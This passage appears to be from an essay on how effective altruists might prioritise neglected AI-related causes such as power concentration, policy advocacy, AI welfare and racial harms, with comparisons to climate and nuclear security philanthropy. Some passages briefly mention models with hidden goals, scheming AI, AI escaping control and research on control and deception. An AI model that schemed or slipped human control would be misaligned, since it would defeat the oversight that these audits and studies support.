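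Work on this problem can do harm. Publicising how a small group might seize power could give someone the idea or persuade rivals to move first. Giving the government more control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but easier for officials to do so. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind in their existing jobs, and leaves direct work to those well placed to do it. Technical defences are less dangerous to work on. An audit that looks for hidden goals in a model protects against both scheming owners and scheming AI, so some AI safety researchers can help without changing fields.

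### Policy advocacy and public communication

Safety research reduces risk only if companies or governments act on it. Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work in AI, and his review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. He spent three months on it and soon narrowed his search to two subjects: advocacy about existential risk, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He has no background in policy and expects he missed important things.

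Rethink Priorities writes in the review's summary that, according to "quick estimates", work on getting safety proposals adopted receives less than 10 percent as much money as research. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the split. But he cites Jason Green-Lowe, who estimated from LinkedIn data that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate. If that ratio holds for the 500 people McAleese counted in governance, policy and advocacy, about 125 of them are advocates.

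Few of those talk to policymakers about extinction. Dickens lists seven organisations that do, some of which have at most one person working on this full-time. He found only three that draft laws on existential risk, one of which had mostly shut down. Drafting matters because a legislator willing to sponsor a safety bill may never write one. Dickens thinks a few people could produce a lot of legislation by building on existing research and hiring law firms for the technical wording.

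Of the four areas, advocacy has probably changed the most since he wrote. Public First and its donors have since put money into politics, so the 10 percent figure is probably out of date. But election advertising doesn't replace the work of explaining loss of control to committees and drafting legislation, which may be about as neglected as before.

Public communication can backfire. Dickens thinks warnings about how powerful AI will become have encouraged people to start AI companies and to race China. He wants campaigners to stress that AI could escape control no matter who builds it. He worries less than many people about advocacy turning the public against safety, because his earlier research found that peaceful protests increased support for their causes. He admits he has no direct evidence that milder advocacy does too.

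Dickens makes his case for work on animals with a short calculation. It assumes a 20 percent chance that AI aligned with human wishes will still be bad for animals, and treats the problem as a fifth as important as AI safety. If the problem gets a twentieth of the money, as the summary suggests, then with logarithmic returns the next dollar does four times as much good there. This also assumes that a dollar is equally able to change the outcome in both fields. Dickens suggests persuading companies to train their models to consider animals, and reports that one leading company already uses a test of this. But he doubts that current training methods will work on superintelligent AI.

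### Present harms to particular groups

AI already treats some groups worse than others. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models biased against speakers of African American English. Safety measures can make this worse. Several of the papers they found report that toxic-language filters, or alignment training itself, harm speakers of that dialect.

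To see how researchers divide their attention, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers. A language model sorted each into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A later version of the model reviewed the 8,374 papers that appeared to be about safety or ethics, removed those that only touched on either, and recorded whether each one discussed race. A model from another company repeated both steps on samples, and its decisions about which papers to keep at the first step matched the original model's 98 percent of the time. One of the researchers then reviewed the labels that differed and chose the original model's for 96 of 131.

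The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, passing the share on ethics, which stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

The figure of eight partly reflects the definitions, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. They told the model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. So they also checked how the 254 papers focused on race described the harm, and only three used the vocabulary of safety.

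These results show that safety researchers rarely study race, but not that safety research has displaced research on race. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24 to 0.34 percent of all papers the conferences accepted. This research grew a little faster than AI research as a whole but far more slowly than safety research.

Silva and Oduro reject the priorities of effective altruists. Following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics, and they object to treating extinction as a catastrophe and racism as only bias. Dickens, by contrast, knows of no cost-effectiveness estimate that supports focusing on AI's lesser harms, and thinks people who give little weight to future generations should probably work on farm animal welfare instead. An estimate might not settle their disagreement, because the two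 sides differ on what should count as a catastrophe.

They do agree that AI has attracted money and attention while important problems remain neglected. Silva and Oduro's data support this even by effective altruists' standards. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These conferences have nine times as much research on racial harm as on those dangers, although much of the work on catastrophic risk appears in reports by companies and nonprofits.

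Present harms also have their own funders. Ten foundations have pooled money in a fund called Humanity AI, whose first round supported twelve organisations, according to Granted AI, a website for grant applicants. Researchers seem to lack the means to study people directly. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Most valued such studies but were short of time, money and participants. Technical researchers valued the studies less than the others did.

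### Whether these fields can use more people

A field's absorptive capacity is how many more people or how much more money it can use well now. MacAskill admits that the newer AI problems have much less of it than AI safety, because they lack organisations and fellowships. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he compares them to work on AI takeover around 2014.

The comparison is encouraging because people who joined AI safety that early had a great deal of influence. But MacAskill chose a field that went on to succeed, and other ideas that looked just as promising in 2014 may have failed. AI safety also had eight years to develop between 2014 and 2022, when Hilton still put it at only about 300 people. A field starting now would have only three years if AGI arrives that soon.

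Dickens considers AI welfare, coups and several similar problems extremely important and more neglected than alignment, but he set them aside. He argues that if advanced AI can help solve them, there is little point in working on them now, and if it can't, perhaps because the first people to control it fix their values in place, there is almost no hope of solving them in time. He would rather slow AI down. He acknowledged that AI might take long enough for early work to help, but thought this too specific to be likely. His own forecast suggests otherwise, because a 25 to 75 percent chance of transformative AI within five years leaves at least a 25 percent chance that it takes longer. Some of the work is also quick. A company could start keeping secure records of how it trains its models without waiting for a complete theory of how to prevent coups.

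### Set-up costs and the break-even point

In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes looking into problems that almost nobody was working on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. He had considered this neglect an advantage but came to see its drawbacks. People starting on such a problem have no experts to learn from, every employee of a new organisation is a beginner, and donors have never heard of the issue. He calls this a minor argument against new causes, because it can be worth finding out whether one is promising.

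Skills from nearby fields can make it easier to start work on a neglected problem. A commenter guessed that advocates for farm animals could use their usual methods to help fish sold as bait. saulius replied that their campaigns against companies wouldn't work, because bait sellers have few customers who care about fish, but that their lobbying experience would be useful. Similarly, methods for auditing AI models can be used in work on power concentration as well as AI safety, while many questions about AI welfare need people trained in philosophy or neuroscience.

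Suppose 1,000 people work on one problem and 30 on another, and the problems are equally important and tractable. If returns are logarithmic, the good an extra person does is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem, so an extra person would do about 33 times as much good in the smaller field.

Now suppose a newcomer has ten useful years. In the small field, four of them go on learning things that nobody can teach and on building an organisation. The advantage falls to 20 times. If work in the small field is also less likely to be tractable, it falls further:

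advantage = (1,000/30) × (1 − s/T) × q,

where T is the number of useful years, s is the number spent setting up, and q is the small field's chance of being tractable divided by the large field's. With T = 10 and s = 4, the two fields are equally good when q is 5 percent. If the large field has a 50 percent chance of being tractable, the small one needs only 2.5 percent.

That result depends on having ten years, and on returns being logarithmic even in a field of 30 people. 80,000 Hours suspects that returns may even increase until about 100 people work on a problem. If an extra person does no more good in a field of 30 than in a field of 100, the advantage starts at 10 times instead of 33 times.

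| Useful years, with four spent setting up | Value of an extra person among the first 100 | Advantage of the small field if equally tractable | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Falls as people join | 20 times | 5% |
| 10 | Stays the same | 6 times | 17% |
| 5 | Falls as people join | 6.7 times | 15% |
| 5 | Stays the same | 2 times | 50% |

The problems may also differ in importance. If the small one is an eleventh as important as alignment, as in the earlier example of MacAskill's eleven areas, it still comes out ahead only in the top row, and by less than two to one. So a tiny headcount is a good reason to look closely at a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the next person will do more good there.

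Set-up time also matters less to a group. If the four years are the time needed to found one organisation, ten people who share the work lose about five months each. In the most favourable case, with ten useful years and logarithmic returns, they would do about 28 times as much good per person as in the large field, compared with 20 times for someone working alone. A commenter on saulius's post argued more generally that a large investment can get past the set-up costs, while a small one, or one spread over several new causes, may achieve very little.

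### Who should move

Founders have the strongest case for entering the newer fields, because these fields lack organisations and funders are offering to pay for new ones. Founders also create jobs, so the field can use more people. The main reason to hesitate is that AI safety needs founders too, so the choice should depend on what the founder knows. For example, someone who has overseen military contracts could do work on autonomous weapons that few AI safety founders could.

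For researchers, s matters most. A security engineer who can already detect tampering with a model might need only a year to become useful on secret loyalties, which would raise the advantage in the top row of the table from 20 to 30 times. In its call, Longview offered to pay for some of the transition, including time off teaching, further training and living costs. In advocacy, experience of government matters more than research skill. Dickens cites the 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that the number of former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists was one of the best predictors of its success.

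Donors can support this work without retraining, but they need someone to fund. In AI welfare and power concentration, large funders are already looking for applicants, so another donor adds most by finding projects those funders have missed or can't support. For instance, Longview's funding call on power concentration excluded partisan work and anything meant to influence elections. Lack of money is more likely to limit studies of how AI affects people, where researchers say they can't pay for the time or participants they need.

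Most newcomers should wait before working directly on power concentration. Hadshar says there aren't many jobs doing so, and the table doesn't count the harm that failed work on this problem can do. She advises people who doubt their own judgement, and have nobody with good judgement to check their plans, to work on something else. A student interested in preventing coups could first spend a few years in computer security, constitutional law or government. That would shorten the set-up time later, and the skills would still be useful if the new field never grew.

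## Whether the success of one cause produces the next

Cause renewal means that new top-priority causes appear as people solve older ones or crowd into them. If one cause's success reliably produced the next, effective altruists would have little reason to worry about a cause filling up. AI safety looks like a partial example, because its growth helps explain where the money and some of the staff for work on AI welfare and power concentration came from. Funders began to support that work soon after AI safety became famous. But people wrote about both problems while AI safety was still tiny, so its growth can't explain where the ideas came from.

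### Three explanations

One explanation is that as more people join AI safety, each additional person does less good there, so some leave for less crowded fields. Another is that researchers notice the newer problems while working on AI safety, and the older field's donors and organisations then supply money and people. Or success may explain very little, because AI progress makes AI safety famous and the newer problems urgent at the same time.

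With logarithmic returns, someone who wants to do the most good should move when

k(new)/R(new) > k(old)/R(old),

where R is the resources a problem receives and k reflects its importance and tractability. Crowding raises R(old). Discovery raises people's estimates of k(new). AI progress can raise k(new) itself, but it probably raises k(old) too, and if it doubles both, nobody has a new reason to move.

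Suppose the old problem has a k of 100 and receives $50 million a year, while the new one has a k of 2 and receives $2 million. The next million dollars does about 2 units of good in the old field and 1 in the new. Crowding alone would reverse the order once the old field received more than $100 million a year. The order would also reverse with no change in funding if the new problem's k rose above 4, perhaps because AI systems had started to look more like conscious beings.

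| Explanation | When the newer causes should grow | Who should join them | What they should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | After AI safety fills up | Donors and junior researchers, who face the most competition | Someone else would do the old work anyway |
| Discovery and supply | Ideas early, organisations once AI safety has money and people to spare | Experienced AI safety staff and their donors | Earlier work led them to the problem |
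| AI progress | After striking advances in AI | Many people with no ties to AI safety | The problem has become urgent |

### What the record shows

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious simulations and mistreats them. A year later the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza published a defence of rights for AI systems. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* cites scholarship from 2020 to 2022 on the dangers of AI, including surveillance, inequality and "power imbalances".

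Only about 300 people worked on AI risk in 2022, and far fewer did in 2014, so crowding can't have produced these ideas. Bostrom's case fits the idea that people discover new causes while working on existing ones, since he came to mind crime while studying AI takeover. But Schwitzgebel and Garza came from academic philosophy, and much of the work on power imbalances belongs to AI ethics, which grew up separately from AI safety. These philosophers and AI ethics researchers would probably have reached the same problems if AI safety had never existed.

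Organised funding came later. The first large call for research on AI consciousness and the first known public grant round on power concentration both date from 2025, after ChatGPT's release and after AI safety funding had begun to climb. These dates fit all three explanations, but the identity of the funders is more informative. Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, which both fund AI safety, have also funded work on AI welfare. Anthropic, whose chief executive once led safety work at OpenAI, hired an AI welfare researcher in 2024. AI safety therefore appears to be supplying resources to the newer field of AI welfare.

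Few of the people who moved have publicly explained why. MacAskill gives the fullest account in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, citing importance first and the shortage of trained people second. He says crowding in AI safety makes the newer areas a better use of effort, but isn't what drew his attention to them. He also rejects the idea that he left effective altruism for AI, and says he is applying the same principles to a changed world. One philosopher's reasons are weak evidence about the few dozen other people in these fields. Researchers could survey them about what they did before and whether they would have moved if AI safety had stayed small.

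Success can also make the next cause harder to find. MacAskill says very few people now look for new causes, because those who could are busy with the existing ones. He also fears that the movement will become fixed on its present priorities, as he thinks environmentalists did when they kept opposing nuclear power.

Yet growth makes the search for new causes more valuable. MacAskill sketches a model of how the movement turns money and labour into good, and a simplified version is

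V = A√M,

where M is the movement's resources and A is how well it uses them. If M quadruples, a given improvement in A does twice as much good as before, while another unit of M does half as much. A richer movement should therefore put more effort into choosing causes.

### Rapid change as a reason to move

MacAskill gave another argument for new priorities in reply to Nick Laing's defence of the older causes. He thinks the next two decades will more likely than not bring more change and intellectual development than the last couple of centuries did. He says it would be very surprising if the right priorities before such a period stayed right throughout it. This argument doesn't depend on AI safety's success in attracting donors.

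But the world can change enormously without changing which cause comes first. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a cause with a four-point lead does 100 times as much good per dollar as its rival, so the two would swap places only if their relative value shifted by more than a factor of 100. AI progress might increase AI safety's lead. MacAskill's argument is a better reason to check priorities often than to expect any particular new one. He plans to keep his own focus for the next five years and then reconsider it.

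### Who made AI risk mainstream

AI safety's success can have produced new causes only if the movement succeeded, and some effective altruists doubt that it did. In 2026 a former journalist wrote on the EA Forum that he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss effective altruists' interest in AI. One reader agreed that the people who worried early had been right about AI's progress, but questioned whether they had changed anything. The reader argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI familiar decades earlier, that the Pope and the UN might have issued the same warnings once language models became powerful, and that companies had commercial reasons to find out how their models worked.

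Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes for new researchers. Many of the people who built these took low-paid or unglamorous jobs to do it. The defenders said some of the work would have happened anyway, but later. Another reader objected that this list didn't address the sceptic's questions about whether any of it had reduced the danger and what would have happened without it.

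People also disagree about whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, led politicians to take AI risk seriously. One view is that they would have ignored the subject until they saw a striking product. Researchers, similarly, tend to worry about AI risk in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, became concerned as they came to expect it sooner. The opposing view is that ChatGPT could easily have reassured politicians, because it was useful and mostly harmless. Without respected scientists and executives warning of extinction, governments might have concluded that AI was safe and just tried to speed it up.

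Campos and Schiff's history suggests that both ChatGPT and the existing AI safety movement mattered. By 2022 the field already had researchers, a large donor and allies inside the leading AI companies. Three events in 2023 then kept AI risk in the news: an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton's resignation from Google, and a one-sentence statement on extinction. Existing nonprofits organised the letter and the statement. By one count, grants for AI governance rose from $1.5 million in 2020 to $10.3 million in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and reached $18.4 million in 2023. Donors therefore increased their funding before the public took much interest, but governments set up their safety institutes only afterwards. Most likely, ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, and the movement supplied many of the arguments about its risks.

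The movement may also have helped create ChatGPT. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor, and that Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of the grant say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. If they are wrong, early work on AI risk sped up the technology that later made the risk famous, so AI progress isn't a fully separate explanation.

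### Climate change

Crowding clearly redirected some climate donors. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) wrote in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, a report for Founders Pledge, that foundations had given about $2 billion in 2020 and would probably give almost twice as much in 2021. They concluded that the average remaining opportunity had probably become less valuable, and advised donors to look for opportunities that the new money wasn't funding.

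Ackva and colleagues found large gaps in climate philanthropy. Industry received about 2 percent of the money, even after its funding had doubled. The US and Europe received about 45 percent, though at most 15 percent of future emissions will come from there. The researchers don't call this a mistake, because policies in rich countries can make clean technology cheaper everywhere. They also estimated that if nuclear power had received a quarter of philanthropic spending on clean electricity in 2020, the new pledges would cut its share to about 6 percent without reducing its funding. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar for nuclear power would do as much good as before, and it would look better only because the next dollar for renewables would do less.

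Founders Pledge has since made large grants on this reasoning. According to its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), the fund granted $39 million in 2025, more than half of all it had ever granted. It committed $22.8 million of that to building up right-of-centre American groups that work on climate and clean energy. All such groups together had been receiving about $30 million a year, so one funder's grant could make them noticeably less neglected, even if spread over several years.

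These donors kept funding climate work and moved mostly towards options that people already knew about, such as carbon capture. Success may have exposed one new obstacle, slow permitting, which mattered more as clean power became cheaper. Founders Pledge now describes permitting as "the critical constraint on faster clean energy deployment".

AI donors would find this strategy harder to copy. Climate donors can compare spending with emissions to find gaps. Campos and Schiff note that people working on extreme AI risks have few such measures, partly because nobody can learn from past extinctions. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, finds the two causes strikingly alike, but thinks people understand the effects of advanced AI less well. A neglected part of climate change is therefore easier to recognise as valuable than a neglected part of AI.

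### Nuclear security

A well-known cause can become neglected again without anyone solving it. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private giving to nuclear security at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about $15 million of that, but in 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* attributes the decision to a review that concluded the programme would not meet its goals in time.

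Nuclear security was losing funding as the danger grew. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports grantees saying that nuclear security suffered more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of ten core grantees had secured some replacement funding. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave.

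How neglected nuclear risk became depends on which spending is counted. Longview planned to give about $10 million a year, which would fill most of the gap left by MacArthur. One forum commenter estimated that total spending on nuclear risk, including by governments, was about $4 billion a year, of which MacArthur's grants were a tiny part.

| Money counted | Before | After MacArthur's exit | Rise in the value of the next dollar, logarithmic returns |
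|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, with no replacement | $47 million | $32 million | 47% |
| Philanthropy, with Longview's $10 million | $47 million | $42 million | 12% |
| All spending, with no replacement | about $4 billion | $15 million less | 0.4% |

The first two rows are better guides for a donor who wants to fund independent research or criticism of government policy, since governments are unlikely to pay for much of either. The last row is a better guide for work that a government department could do just as well.

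New funders have only partly rebuilt the field. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) describes a group of donors that planned to give the money over two years. That is about $5 million a year, the size of the gap Toma had predicted, but some of the donors were already funding nuclear work. Their first open call drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). The success rate, about 2.4 percent, is close to the rates at many AI safety fellowships. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a field is crowded, since a field that is short of money can have one too.

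AI safety depends more on one funder than nuclear security did. MacArthur supplied about a third of nuclear philanthropy, while Coefficient Giving expects to supply about 55 percent of the AI safety grants on the funder bulletin's list for 2026. If Coefficient Giving left and nobody replaced it, the next dollar would do more than twice as much good, assuming logarithmic returns. Founders Pledge already lists a major funder's exit from AI safety as a possible use for its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which saves money for moments when it will do more good. However, the AI industry keeps creating wealthy people who care about the problem, which gives AI safety a protection that nuclear security lacks.

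### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Effective altruists might still have urgent problems to find even if all their present causes succeeded. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that nearly every past society committed grave wrongs without recognising them, so present societies probably do too. The Romans, for example, were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale and involves much of society.

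He has a second argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that each of 15 practices, such as how a country treats prisoners or farm animals, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

The chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe is then 54 percent. Williams thinks the true chance is higher, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes rule each other out. A country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, for example. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance would rise to 75 percent. But the mistakes might tend to occur together, perhaps because one faulty intuition lies behind many of them. If all 15 judgements were right or wrong together, the chance would be only 5 percent.

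On this argument, new causes don't depend on the success of earlier ones. If people permanently resolved five of the 15 practices, there would still be a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe among the other ten. Success leaves fewer wrongs to discover, though it may free people to look for those that remain.

AI welfare fits the argument well because one of the mistakes Williams describes is being wrong about who matters morally, though none of his examples involves AI. Power concentration fits less well because it is mainly a future danger rather than a wrong that society is already committing. Recognizing a wrong also doesn't guarantee that people will work to end it. An EA Forum post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, says that factory farming is a catastrophe already under way. Philosophers have condemned it for about 50 years, yet it remains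 one of the most neglected causes.

Williams doubts that people can guard against each possible wrong separately, because many have an equally serious opposite. For example, a society could cause a catastrophe by fighting too many foreign wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress, savings, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, so that a society can change course quickly once it sees a mistake. Effective altruists who agreed would keep some money uncommitted and pay some people to look for new causes, however well the present ones were going.
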